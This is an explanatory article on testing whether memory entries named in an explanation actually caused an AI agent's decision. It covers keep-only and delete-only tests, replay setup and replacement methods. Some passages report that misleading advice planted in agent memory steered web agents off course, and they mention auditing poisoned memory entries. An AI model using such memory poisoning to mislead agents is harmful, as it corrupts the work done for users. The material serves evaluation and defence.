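# Sufficiency and necessity tests for memory subsets offered as explanations of agent decisions

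## Agent memory, decisions, and the two tests

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, such as sending a message or calling a tool, and receiving the result. Many agents keep records between actions, and those records influence later choices. Explanations of an agent's decision often consist of a short list of the records that led to it. Two tests can check such an explanation. The sufficiency test reruns the agent with only the listed records in memory and checks whether it makes the same decision. The necessity test reruns the agent with the listed records removed and everything else in place, and checks whether the decision changes. Both tests come from older work on text classifiers, where researchers wanted to know which words in a document had produced its label. Several studies from 2026 apply the same idea to agent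 memory.

### How a stored entry reaches a decision

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) divides agent memory by where it is stored. Internal memory is in the model's weights and the temporary states it computes while running. External memory is outside the model, in a database or text file that the agent explicitly writes to and reads from. The two tests concern external memory because a tester can delete one record without changing the others. Changing a model's weights to remove a single fact may disturb other things the model has learned.

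Zhang, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents*, break the use of memory into three operations. Writing, W, turns the agent's latest action a and the environment's response o into something worth storing. Management, P, folds this into the existing contents M, perhaps by merging similar items, summarising them or dropping old ones. Reading, R, picks out whatever bears on the context c of the next action, and the selected text becomes part of the prompt. In one line, with t counting the steps:

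aₜ₊₁ = LLM{R(P(Mₜ₋₁, W({aₜ, oₜ})), cₜ₊₁)}

One example of an agent using memory is a travel assistant that books a flight, stores the arrival time, and needs it two steps later to plan the order of the sightseeing. Memory in the narrow sense covers only the current attempt at a task. In the broad sense, which applies here, it also covers earlier attempts, other tasks and outside documents.

Agents usually retrieve memory entries by similarity. Software converts every entry and the current query into vectors, finds the entries whose vectors are closest to the query's, and appends their text to the prompt. The closest entries may not be useful, and Huang and colleagues list irrelevant retrievals as a persistent weakness of external memory.

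A *memory entry* is one separately stored record, which may be an observation, a fact, a past episode, a rule or a summary. The *memory store* is everything the agent has kept. The *retrieved set* is the part of the store that entered the model's input for the decision under test. *Full memory* is the reference condition, meaning either the retrieved set or the store as it was when the agent decided.

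An invented case makes the rest easier to follow. A customer-support agent handles a complaint, retrieves six entries and issues a refund:

- m1: the customer is premium
- m2: premium refunds need no approval
- m3: a manager approved this refund
- m4: the customer prefers email
- m5: the customer rated an earlier refund five stars
- m6: the parcel is nine days late

We define this agent to refund if it has both m1 and m2, or if it has m3. Nothing else in its memory affects the decision. We aren't given such a rule for real agents, which is why we need tests. Because we know this agent's rule, we can see where a test is right and where it misleads.

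### What an explanation claims

This agent would have refunded the customer even if the parcel had arrived on time, so the late delivery recorded in m6 is not the reason for the refund. A bystander would probably still cite m6, because it sounds plausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to assess its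 reasoning would not need the explanation, and everyone else can only report whether it appeals to them.

The faithfulness of an explanation does not depend on whether the decision was correct. If an agent refunds a fraudster because of a forged approval note, the decision is bad, but an explanation that names the note is still faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of explanations in vision-language tasks, quotes a definition in which Camburu warns against confusing a description of how a model decided with a sound argument for the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should therefore not use human-provided correct answers, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines plausibility as being convincing about the model's prediction, regardless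 of whether the model was right.

One way to check an explanation is to read the agent's transcript. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) gives rules for when to credit an action to a memory entry. For example, running the tests in a code repository doesn't count unless the agent used a detail that only memory supplied. Quoting an entry doesn't count as a decision based on it if no action follows, and an action that simply carries out the task instructions is explained by those instructions. These rules are sensible, but they also accept the agent's explicit statement that an entry prompted an action, which is the kind of claim that might need checking.

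The alternative is to alter the experience an agent is given and check whether its behaviour changes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* to measure "experience faithfulness", which they define as the causal dependence of an agent's decisions on that experience. They found that agents often disregard condensed summaries of past experience even when their memory holds nothing else. An entry's presence in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that it affected the agent's decision.

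### The two tests

Let V be the full memory, S the *offered subset* (the entries the explanation names), and V \ S the remaining entries. Let F(M) be the decision the agent reaches with memory M on *replay*, when a tester reruns the agent from the decision's saved state and changes only the memory. F(V) is the decision to be explained.

The **keep-only test** makes S the agent's only memory. The offered subset passes if F(S) = F(V).

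The **delete-only test** removes S and leaves all other memory in place. The offered subset passes if F(V \ S) ≠ F(V).

The late-parcel explanation fails both tests. The agent issues no refund when it has only m6, and it still issues one when m6 is deleted. The subset {m1, m2, m3} passes both tests because it contains everything the agent's rule can use. The subset {m3} passes the keep-only test but fails the delete-only test, because m1 and m2 remain to trigger the refund.

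A subset can pass both tests even if it contains irrelevant entries. For example, {m1, m2, m3} still passes both when m4 is added, although the customer's preference for email is irrelevant to the decision. Even the whole of V trivially passes the keep-only test, but it explains nothing. This is the reason for looking for a *minimal sufficient set*, a subset that preserves the decision and has no smaller part that does. In the refund case, {m1, m2} is a minimal sufficient set because neither entry produces a refund alone.

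*Beyond Marginal Influence* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) uses this notation for agent memory, with F(S) as the agent's whole sequence of actions. It also defines a single-entry version of the delete-only test, in which entry i has an effect of 1 if F(V \ {i}) differs from F(V) and 0 otherwise. All these definitions assume that F always gives the same output for a given memory. Real agents can decide differently on identical runs, in which case differences between probabilities replace the equalities.

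### Behavioural and evidential sufficiency

A subset that passes the keep-only test has *behavioural sufficiency*, meaning that it alone reproduces the agent's decision, right or wrong. A subset has *evidential sufficiency* if it contains the information that the task's rule requires for the correct decision, whatever the agent does with that information. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary call this logical sufficiency.

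Suppose the company ended the premium exemption last week and now requires a manager's approval for every refund, but nobody updated m2. The subset {m1, m2} still makes the agent issue the refund, so it is behaviourally sufficient, but it no longer contains the evidence that the company's rule requires. Conversely, a subset can contain all the required evidence and still not be behaviourally sufficient, because the agent fails to act on it.

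Subrahmanyam and Choudhary measured how often subsets that preserve a model's decision also contain the required evidence. They built synthetic workflows with known rules, so they could check any subset for that evidence. Four language models then judged subsets on 432 tasks each, while a search procedure removed entries as long as the model's decision stayed the same. The procedure guarantees that every final subset preserves the decision, but the share that also contained the required evidence ranged from 58.6% for Qwen2.5-14B to 84.5% for Gemma-4-12B. Qwen was right on 98.8% of tasks with full memory, so wrong initial decisions explain little of its shortfall. More probably, it kept giving the same answer after the evidence for it had been removed, which is easy to do when the only answers are yes and no.

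*Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines what the model can see as sufficient exactly when every complete history that would look the same to it under the publicly stated rules yields the same answer. Sufficiency therefore depends on the question. In the paper's example, a device log records an accepted switch to channel A at time 10 and has no mark showing that the log is complete. The log is insufficient to determine which channel the device is on at time 20, because an unseen switch to B could have followed. It is sufficient to determine which channel the device switched to first, because the answer is A in every compatible history.

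They then asked two models questions about truncated logs, with instructions to reply that the answer was undetermined if the log did not settle it. In 203 cases they could prove that the visible log was insufficient. Qwen3-32B still matched the answer from the complete history in 87 of these cases and abstained in only seven. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched it in 85 and abstained in 21. The logs were synthetic and both models ran with their reasoning mode off, so the rates may not carry over to other agents. Even so, the results affect how to read the keep-only test, because they show that a decision can stay the same on a subset that gives no adequate grounds for it.

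The same problem arises in question answering from long-term memory. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) describes a question about the number of days between an order and its arrival. Retrieval returned the order and several other photography-related records but missed the arrival, which was stored in another session and fell below the cutoff because it was less similar to the question. Every retrieved entry might look relevant even though the set doesn't contain the answer. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) scores the evidence and the answer separately for this reason. It lists partial evidence, prior knowledge, guessing, and mistakes in the sufficiency labels as possible causes when an answer is right but the evidence is insufficient.

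### Where the tests come from

The scores in current use go back to a benchmark for text classifiers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which human annotators had marked the snippets of text that support each label. Such a snippet is a *rationale*, and a model can produce rationales as well. Write mⱼ(x) for the probability that a classifier m assigns to its predicted class j on the input x, and r for the rationale offered for that prediction. Their two measures are:

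comprehensiveness = mⱼ(x) − mⱼ(x \ r)

sufficiency = mⱼ(x) − mⱼ(r)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the rationale is removed, so a large drop favours the rationale. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so a small drop favours it. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread because it suggests that higher is better, so "sufficiency gap" is the clearer term. DeYoung and colleagues credit earlier papers by Zaidan and colleagues (2007) and Yu and colleagues (2019) for the ideas, and they describe the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

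The benchmark's results also show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. On movie reviews, the classifier's attention weights (internal scores of how strongly it weighs each word) agreed better with the human-marked rationales than the scores from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. Attention scored 0.417 and LIME 0.280, on a measure where higher is better. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, averaged over several rationale lengths, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention, which means the words it picked out had more influence on the classifier.

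The idea of a minimal sufficient set comes from a separate source, *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which considers a model that makes a decision whenever its output f(x) reaches a threshold τ. A *sufficient input subset* is a minimal set of input features that keeps the output at or above τ when a mask hides all the others, so each subset has to pass a keep-only test. Carter and colleagues look for a collection of such subsets that do not overlap, and they require the whole collection to pass a delete-only test, in which hiding it brings the output below τ. One beer review in their data contained three separate subsets, each enough for the model to predict a good score for aroma.

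If the average input already reaches the threshold, the method returns nothing. Carter and colleagues treat this as a default decision, for which no particular feature of the input is responsible. Similarly, if an agent makes the same decision with an empty memory, passing the keep-only test is nearly worthless as evidence. An older approach finds a small subset whose removal flips the decision. Carter and colleagues preferred sufficiency because the older approach can produce artefacts that are hard to interpret, and its rationales still depend heavily on the rest of the input.

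### From tokens to memory entries

A text classifier's input is the document, so removing words removes the evidence. An agent's memory is only part of its input. A keep-only test leaves in place the instructions, the customer's message, and whatever the model learned in training. Zhao and colleagues say one reason agents make little use of their stored experience is that this prior knowledge is already enough for some tasks.

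Entries also differ from words in a review because a retrieval step chose them and, in many cases, the agent wrote them itself. With a different store, the retrieval step might have chosen other entries. If m5 were the agent's own summary of an earlier conversation, deleting m5 could leave the same information in the store, in the conversation itself. Duplicates of this kind are common enough that both surveys treat merging or deduplicating entries as routine upkeep. The store may also contain both an outdated rule and its replacement, and deleting one can change the decision simply because it no longer contradicts the other.

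Jacovi and Goldberg observe that tests which erase parts of the input rely on the assumption that the parts contribute independently, which they decline to endorse. This assumption looks doubtful for memory entries, since m1 has no effect in the refund case unless m2 is also present.

Finally, a classifier outputs a label and stops, whereas an agent's decision leads to a tool call, the tool's result, often a new memory entry, and another decision. An entry that mattered at the first step may have no visible connection to the last. A tester can still intervene on the memory. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) applies the logic of causal intervention to the external memory and leaves the model's internals alone. But before rerunning the agent with different memory, the tester needs to specify which decision is under test, which memory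 counts as full, and when the memory is changed.

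## Fixing the decision, the memory and the point of intervention

### Which decision to test

The refund agent might look up the order, call the refund tool, write to the customer and close the ticket. An explanation of its decision could cover one of those actions, the final state of the ticket, or the whole sequence, and each needs a different replay.

To test a single tool call, the tester restores the state just before the call, changes the memory and records the agent's next action. The replay can stop before the tool runs, so it needs no working environment and later steps can't affect the result. To test a final answer or an outcome, the tester must let the agent continue, and later steps may undo the effect of the memory change. Suppose the agent declines the refund after the tester deletes m1, m2 and m3, but then opens the customer's account page, finds the premium status and the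 refund policy there, and pays the refund. The tester would find that the deletion changed the refund call at its original step but not the ticket's final state.

A single call can also come too early to show an effect. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) ran web-browsing agents on each task without memory and then again, from the same environment seed, with a short passage of advice in the prompt. In their Entry-Propagation-Recovery scheme, entry is whether the memory changes the first action it could affect, propagation is whether the change carries forward, and recovery is whether the agent returns to a correct path. The advice was either helpful or "conflicting", meaning plausible but wrong for the task. The agent saw it at the first step only, at every step, or from the third step on.

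The wrong advice took effect at different points in the two benchmarks Chen and colleagues used. On 77 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites, a language model acting as judge found that the agent's first action followed the wrong advice in 63% to 72% of tasks, depending on which of five models ran the agent. On MemTrapBench, a set of 231 longer tasks that they built, the wrong advice changed Qwen3.5-27B's first action in only 0.4% of runs. But 68.4% of those runs left the no-memory path at some point, and the success rate fell from 22.5% to 1.3%, so a test of the first action would have missed almost all of the effect. Chen and colleagues explain that the MemTrapBench passages describe a strategy, which has no effect until the agent reaches the part of the site where it applies.

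They measure propagation by comparing two schedules:

propagation factor = (change in success when the memory is visible at every step) / (change in success when it is visible at the first step only)

For wrong advice on WebArena, the factor was 1.2 for Qwen3.5-9B, 2.4 for Qwen3.5-27B and 4.8 for Gemma-4-26B, so repeated exposure made the damage worse. The outcomes of the 77 tasks had already proved sensitive to memory, which probably inflates the effects. Still, a tester who replays a whole trajectory has to say whether the deletion lasts for one step or the rest of the run, because the results can differ considerably.

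In the three models with a full breakdown on MemTrapBench, 45% to 61% of runs with wrong advice later returned to actions like those of the no-memory run, but only 1.3% succeeded at the task. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to early mistakes that the agent could not reverse, such as submitting the wrong form. If a tester compared only the last few actions, many of these runs would look unaffected.

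Task success is also a poor proxy for the decision. *Delivered, Not Used* judged memory use from the transcripts of 8,000 software-engineering runs. The agent still succeeded in 5 of the 16 runs where its use of memory was judged harmful, and failed in 23.2% of those where it was judged beneficial.

The best decision to test is usually the action that the explanation names, at the step where the agent took it. A trajectory-level test suits a broader explanation, such as the claim that an old episode shaped the agent's whole approach.

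### What counts as the same decision

Testing whether F(S) = F(V) requires a rule for when two decisions count as the same. The strictest rule requires identical action strings. A looser one requires the same type of action with the same arguments, and an even looser one requires only the same semantic branch, such as "refund" rather than "no refund". The tester can also have a human or a model judge whether the decisions match.

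A stricter rule for what counts as the same decision means that more replays count as changed, which makes the delete-only test easier to pass and the keep-only test harder. A tester who picks the rule after seeing the results could therefore get almost any subset through one of the tests.

The choice of rule can reverse the conclusion about whether a memory matters. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, studied a robot controller that moves two identical-looking blocks among three trays and has to remember earlier moves to choose the next tray. They built 24 pairs of histories that ended in the same current input but called for different trays. Swapping the histories changed the motor commands in all 24 pairs, so the memory always made a difference under the identical-action rule. The swap never changed the chosen tray, so the memory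 made no difference under the semantic-branch rule. The experiment swapped histories rather than deleting them, but the two rules can also give different results in either of our tests.

For agents that act through text, each rule for comparing decisions can misclassify some cases. Chen and colleagues define the point of divergence between two trajectories as the first step where the action verb or the targeted page element differs, ignoring differences in typed text. This makes sense for navigation, but it would treat refunds of 40 euros and 400 euros, typed into the same box, as the same decision. Comparing raw strings can instead count one decision as two, because the identifiers of page elements can differ for unrelated reasons. With Qwen3.5-27B, the wrong advice changed the first action string on 66 of 77 WebArena tasks, but the judge rated the new action as following the advice on only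 51. A judge can recognise that two different clicks serve the same plan, but it also makes errors. Chen and colleagues had to instruct theirs that a click may have worked even if the page address stayed the same.

Requiring identical trajectories is especially risky. Chen and colleagues ran a control using advice from a different task on the same type of site. This advice diverted 64.9% of Qwen3.5-27B's runs on MemTrapBench, nearly as many as the wrong advice did, but the success rate barely changed (23.8%, against 22.5% with no memory). If any departure counted as a changed decision, an irrelevant entry would look necessary about as often as a harmful one.

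The rule for what counts as the same decision should be as specific as the explanation's claim. If the explanation is about why the agent paid a refund, a refund of any amount counts, but an explanation of why it refunded 40 euros also requires the amount to match.

### Deleting from the store or from the input

A tester can delete an entry from the memory store and run retrieval again, in which case retrieval may fetch a substitute. The tester can also delete the entry from the retrieved set and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, so no other entry takes its place.

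To see the difference, add a seventh entry to the refund agent's store:

- m7: a chat log in which the manager approves this refund

The retrieval step returns the six best matches, and m7 ranked seventh, so the agent never received it. Suppose that the agent would treat m7 exactly as it treats m3, and that someone offers {m1, m2, m3} as the explanation of the refund.

| | What the agent sees | Decision | Delete-only test |
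|---|---|---|---|
| Delete from the retrieved set | m4, m5, m6 | no refund | pass |
| Delete from the store, retrieve again | m4, m5, m6, m7 | refund | fail |

Both results are correct, because the two kinds of deletion test different things. Input-level deletion tests whether the agent's decision depended on these entries, given the input it received. Store-level deletion tests whether the agent would have decided otherwise if the entries had never been in its memory, or would do so now if someone removed them. Input-level deletion is normally the right test for explaining a past decision. Store-level deletion suits an audit for choosing which records to remove, which is why *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reruns retrieval each time it takes a suspected poisoned entry out of the store.

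The choice matters less for the keep-only test. A store that holds only {m1, m2, m3} contains no substitutes, so retrieval usually returns those three and the agent sees the same input as after an input-level deletion. The two inputs can still differ if retrieval drops entries below a similarity threshold, or if the agent writes its own search queries and words them differently on the second run.

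A store-level test should record what retrieval returned on each run. Otherwise, if the refund goes through again, the tester can't tell whether the agent needed none of the three entries or retrieved m7 in their place.

### How information survives deletion

Deleting an entry removes one record of a fact, but the fact may be recorded elsewhere. The approval in m3 may also appear in a case summary the agent wrote, in another entry, in an "approved" field in the order system, or in the agent's earlier reasoning, still in the prompt ("the manager has signed off, so I can proceed"). The agent can then refund without m3, and a tester who overlooks the copy will wrongly conclude that the approval was irrelevant.

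In two of the three memory systems that *Delivered, Not Used* examined, most memory deliveries repeated content that the agent could still see. The evaluation keeps crediting actions to an entry after its text has left the prompt, because an agent can act on advice it read earlier.

The agent's earlier reasoning makes it harder to choose where the replay should start. If it starts just before the refund call, everything the agent wrote while m3 was visible remains in the prompt. If it starts before the agent first saw m3, that text is gone, but the agent may take a different route and never reach a comparable refund decision. A third option is to start late and edit the reasoning text, though the agent then continues from words it never wrote. The early start is better when the decision comes soon after the entry first appears. When the gap is long, running both is useful because a decision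 that changes only with the early start suggests that the entry affected it through the agent's own notes.

#### Tracing copies with an execution graph

Copies in summaries and other entries are easier to find if the memory system records how it made them. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) inserts tracing statements into a memory system's source code and builds a graph from the result. The nodes are variables, such as messages, memory entries, summaries and prompts, and operations, such as model calls, retrievals and filters. Each operation o has a set of input variables In(o) and a set of output variables Out(o), and the edges record how data flowed between variables and operations. An ordinary log gives only the order of events, which is little help when an entry written in one session reappears many sessions later.

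To find the copies of m3, the tester starts at its node, lists every operation that took m3 as input, collects the outputs of those operations, and repeats the procedure on each output. Every variable reached this way is a candidate copy. The tester can also follow the edges backwards to find the sources, such as the conversation from which the agent wrote m5. The tester still has to read the candidates. Some will not be real copies, because a summary may have taken in m3 and left out the approval. The graph contains only the operations that developers chose to trace.

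Deng and colleagues built the graph to locate faults in memory systems. A GPT-5.4 agent that followed the graph's edges correctly identified the faulty operation in 38% of 160 failures that human annotators had diagnosed. These results suggest leaving the interpretation to people for now.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, use a similar graph to repair an agent's memory after a bad entry has influenced it. They do not treat an item as affected merely because it came later, and they keep an affected item if it also rests on an unaffected source. The same distinction is useful in a deletion test. If the question is whether the agent needed the information in m3, a summary that repeats m3 and has no other source should be deleted with it. A separate approval in the finance system is independent evidence and should stay.

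Their results also show that complete removal is hard. On 150 test cases, the method corrected the failed answer 85.3% of the time, but the recurrence rate was 26.6% when the agent used the repaired memory again. A broader repair guided by a language model corrected fewer answers (77.3%) but had a lower recurrence rate (12.1%). One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues guarantee that an unsupported derived entry will be removed only if that entry contains a telltale number, identifier, date or status term from the faulty one, so a loose paraphrase could remain in memory.

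#### State that the agent can recover

Even if no copy remains in memory, the agent may be able to look the information up or work it out again. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, give a precise account of what has to be missing before an agent is really without the information. Take some point t in a task. Two histories up to t are equivalent if, whatever inputs may follow, the correct outputs from then on are the same for both. If the possible histories fall into Nₜ groups of this kind, the *execution information requirement* is

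EIRₜ = log₂ Nₜ bits.

This is the least information that must stay accessible for the agent to be sure of finishing correctly. In the paper's example, an agent has explored a timezone bug in one of six ways and now only has to name the file to edit and say whether the returned time should carry a timezone. The six histories lead to only four distinct answers, so two bits are enough, and the other details of the exploration can be discarded.

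The requirement does not depend on how the information is stored. If the refund agent only has to pay or decline, and the correct choice depends on its history, the requirement is one bit. A manager's note, a summary or a field in the order system could hold that bit. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore count external files and retrievable memory as part of what the agent has retained. They distinguish retained information from *available* information, which the agent can reach through its permitted tools and within its budget. A delete-only test removes a fact from the agent's reach only if no available source still contains it.

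Their own experiments contain an example of a leak. The container that runs the tasks also holds the random seed and the program that generated them, so an agent with command-line access might regenerate the data it was supposed to be missing. They therefore restrict the bound for that workload to models without such access.

Recovering a missing result can take several steps. Its *recovery cone* is the set of earlier results and computations needed to rebuild it. In 88 trials, a model had to choose what to read to rebuild a result. It succeeded in 69 and stopped too early in the other 19. The same deletion may therefore change the decision in one run but not in another, depending on whether the model recovers the missing information.

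The effect of missing information is much easier to see when recovery is disabled. On a task where agents had to recall stored values, four models averaged 11.3% accuracy at the steps whose value was missing. Accuracy rose to 100% when Mehrotra and colleagues put the right value back, and it was 0% when they inserted an irrelevant value of the same length. A tester can similarly block the tools that lead back to the deleted fact, but the result then applies to an agent that couldn't look things up. If the explanation concerns the agent as deployed, it is better to leave the tools open, log every lookup, and report separately the replays in which the agent recovered the fact.

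### How large a unit to remove

The obvious unit to test is the whole entry, because the agent stores and retrieves entries whole and explanations usually name them. But a whole entry can be too coarse. The passages that Chen and colleagues used on WebArena were about 100 words long, and each listed things to do and things to avoid. If deleting one changes the decision, the tester still doesn't know which part mattered.

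In one experiment, Chen and colleagues changed details within memory entries rather than whole entries. On 32 tasks with a prominent wrong option, they kept the wrong advice but had a language model replace its references to buttons, colours and positions with plausible ones that did not exist on the page. Qwen3.5-27B's success rate rose from 12.5% to 40.6%, so much of the harm depended on details that let the agent carry out the advice on that page.

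Sentence-level deletion gives this kind of resolution, but it needs more replays and can leave fragments that the agent would never encounter in practice, such as "this applies to her as well" without the sentence that identifies her. It is reasonable to test whole entries first and split only those that affect the decision.

Sometimes the unit should be larger than one entry. If an execution graph shows that two summaries derive entirely from m3, a test of whether the approval mattered should treat m3 and those summaries as one group. The tester should also use the text the agent actually received. *Delivered, Not Used* notes that memory systems may deliver an entry in full, cut off at a length limit, or as a search preview. A stored sentence that never reached the prompt can't explain the decision unless another copy of it influenced the agent.

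### What to freeze

A replay is informative only if the tester changes the memory and holds everything else fixed. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) applies the same principle to observations. At a set point in the run, the software around the agent changes only what the agent sees of the environment, not the environment itself.

Some agent frameworks insert memory into the request to the model without saving it in the conversation history, so a prompt rebuilt from the history may lack the entries under test. *Delivered, Not Used* therefore records requests as they are sent to the model.

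When a test removes some memory entries, the remaining ones should keep their original order and their place in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues moved memory from the system prompt to the end of each page observation, the damage from wrong advice changed by no more than half a percentage point, but the gain that Qwen3.5-27B got from helpful advice fell from 30.7 points to 14.7. Moving memory can therefore change a result more than deleting a minor entry would.

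**The environment and tool outputs.** Saved outputs from the original run are enough for a single tool call. In a longer replay, they are no longer enough once the agent does something new, and the tester then needs a live environment restored from a snapshot. Wang and colleagues note that a rollback can't undo an irreversible effect outside the agent, so tools with side effects need a version that the tester can reset. Without one, each replay of the refund agent might pay the customer again.

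An agent that keeps writing to memory during the replay may restore what the tester removed. In the robot study, Zhang and colleagues cleared the memory bank, but it filled up again from new observations. The tester can either block or allow new writes, but should report which.

The model version, system settings and sampling settings should match the original run. A provider may change a hosted model without changing its name. The original decision may then no longer be reproducible, and the tester has to establish a new reference by running the changed model with full memory. Even an unchanged model's output can vary between runs, so one replay per condition is rarely enough.

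Researchers should check that a freeze has worked. *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a study of where a robot's experience should be stored, matched the environment seed in all 100 of its paired episodes, but 17 failed a check that the starting states were numerically the same. The first state was recorded one motor step into the run, after the arm under test had already made a different first movement and disturbed the simulator's state. The differences were only about one part in ten thousand, but the researchers had to drop the paired statistical test because of them. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, verify that every input other than memory is identical before they include a pair.

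Environments also need to be checked. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which studies agents that operate computers, replays each sequence of actions several times and keeps only those that succeed every time. The equivalent check for memory is to replay the decision with nothing deleted. If the agent doesn't reach its original decision with full memory, a changed decision after a deletion is only weak evidence that the deletion caused the change.

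Before computing any score, the tester should be able to tick off the following:

- Name the decision, and the step at which the agent made it.
- Write down the rule for "same decision" before running any replay.
- Say whether deletion happens in the store or in the retrieved set, and log what the agent saw each time.
- Choose the starting point of the replay, and say how long the deletion lasts.
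- Search summaries, other entries, earlier reasoning, files and tools for copies of the deleted information.
- Fix the unit of deletion, and group an entry with copies that have no other source.
- Save the exact prompt, the entry order, the environment, the tool outputs and the model version.
- Replay with full memory first, and confirm that the original decision comes back.

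## Choosing what replaces the removed entries

### Why an entry can't simply be absent

The refund agent's prompt might introduce its memory with "Here are the six most relevant records" and then number them. If a tester cuts m3, only five records remain under that heading, and the numbers jump from 2 to 4. The agent may respond to this gap by passing the case to a human, which wouldn't show that the manager's approval was the reason for the refund. Every removal method carries some version of this risk, because each one creates a new input that may be unusual for the agent.

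An agent can react strongly to an odd input. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) compares ways of deleting tool output from the working history of software-engineering agents. Token-level deletion removes individual tokens (the word fragments that models read) and leaves scraps of text behind. Turn-level deletion replaces the removed content with an explicit notice. When half of the tool output was deleted immediately, 67 runs of one agent, Trae, got stuck in loops under token-level deletion, compared with eight under turn-level deletion. The agent sometimes mistook the scraps for damage to the code repository and tried to repair it. When the output was deleted later in the run, the difference shrank to nine looping runs against six.

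With 75% of the tool output deleted token by token, a second agent, Mini-SWE-agent, still solved 27 tasks, while Trae solved five. A removal method that is harmless for one agent may therefore disrupt another.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, points out that changes to spacing, capitalisation or punctuation, even removing a comma, can also change a model's output.

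A sham control helps separate these effects from the loss of information. The tester removes the entry and puts the same text back, using the same code as the real test. Zhang and colleagues did this with two robot controllers, rebuilding each robot's memory from its own history. The robots succeeded in 48 of 48 runs with one controller and 47 of 48 with the other, so the procedure itself was nearly harmless. In the single failure, the robot made the right choice but carried out the movement badly. Renumbering or reformatting a text agent's entries without changing what they say is also useful, because it shows how often these changes alone alter the decision.

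### The options

The table shows seven methods applied to the refund agent. Most examples alter m3, the record that a manager approved the refund. Shuffling needs an entry with several steps, so its example uses a stored episode.

| Method | What the agent sees instead | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical deletion | nothing, and the other entries close up | Does the agent decide the same way with one record fewer? |
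| Mask | "m3: UNKNOWN" | Does it decide the same way if it knows that a record exists but can't read it? |
| Empty slot | "m3:" with nothing after it | Is the label or heading enough? |
| Filler | "m3: %$#& %$#&" | Is a block of characters enough? |
| Irrelevant entry | "m3: the warehouse closes at six" | Would any readable record do? |
| Shuffled steps | "paid refund, opened ticket, checked approval" | Does the order of the steps matter? |
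| Changed value | "m3: a manager refused this refund" | Does the decision follow the value in the entry? |

The mask may not be neutral. An agent could read "UNKNOWN" as a statement that nobody knows whether the manager approved, which would add information that wasn't in the original memory and give the agent a reason to be cautious.

The changed value does more than remove m3, because a refusal is evidence against the refund. Under the rule we gave the refund agent, m1 and m2 would still produce a refund, but a real agent might follow the refusal and change its decision even though it never needed m3. This method therefore can't establish necessity, though it does show that the agent responds to the entry's content.

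Zhang and colleagues compared replacing a robot's memory with clearing it. In some runs they inserted a history that called for the opposite target, and in others they emptied the memory bank. The robot's first sustained movement went toward the inserted history's target more often after replacement than after clearing, by 58 percentage points at an early point in the task and by 67 points at a later one. A tester who reports only that "the memory was altered" omits whether it was replaced or cleared, which can change the result this much.

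### Does the agent need the content or just some text?

Zhao and colleagues applied most of these methods to *self-evolving agents*, which improve by accumulating experience while the underlying model stays fixed. They tested four frameworks:

- **ExpeL** collects its experience before deployment and stores both successful attempts and general insights.
- **Dynamic Cheatsheet** updates a compact memory of heuristics, solution templates and code fragments after each task.
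- **ReasoningBank** stores only short lessons, drawn from successes and failures.
- **G-Memory** maintains a memory that several cooperating agents share.

The study covered 13 models, from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and nine benchmarks in question answering, mathematics, simulated household tasks and web use.

#### Two kinds of experience

Zhao and colleagues altered raw and condensed experience separately. Raw experience is the step-by-step record of an earlier successful attempt. Condensed experience is a short lesson, such as the advice to look up an exact name when search results are ambiguous. They left each kind out, emptied it while keeping its heading, or swapped it for irrelevant material, such as the lesson "Literature contains various genres and styles." They also shuffled the steps of raw records, and they damaged some of the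 words in lessons or replaced whole lessons with strings of symbols.

Altering raw experience usually reduced performance substantially. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, replacing the curated examples with irrelevant records cut the success rate of G-Memory with Qwen3-235B from 78.4% to 47.8%. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of the records the agents had collected themselves reduced the success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%, even though every step was still in the prompt.

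Altering the lessons had much less effect. In the same ALFWorld setting with Qwen3-235B, replacing them with filler left the success rate at 77.6%. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, ExpeL with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 with its memory intact and between 47 and 56 with altered lessons. Larger models did better overall, but the contrast between raw and condensed experience remained across six Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

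#### When lessons are all the agent has

The agents might have ignored the lessons because the raw records already contained everything useful. ReasoningBank has no raw records, so it can be used to check this explanation. Zhao and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four groups of tasks from WebArena: an online shop, a content management system, a forum and a map service.

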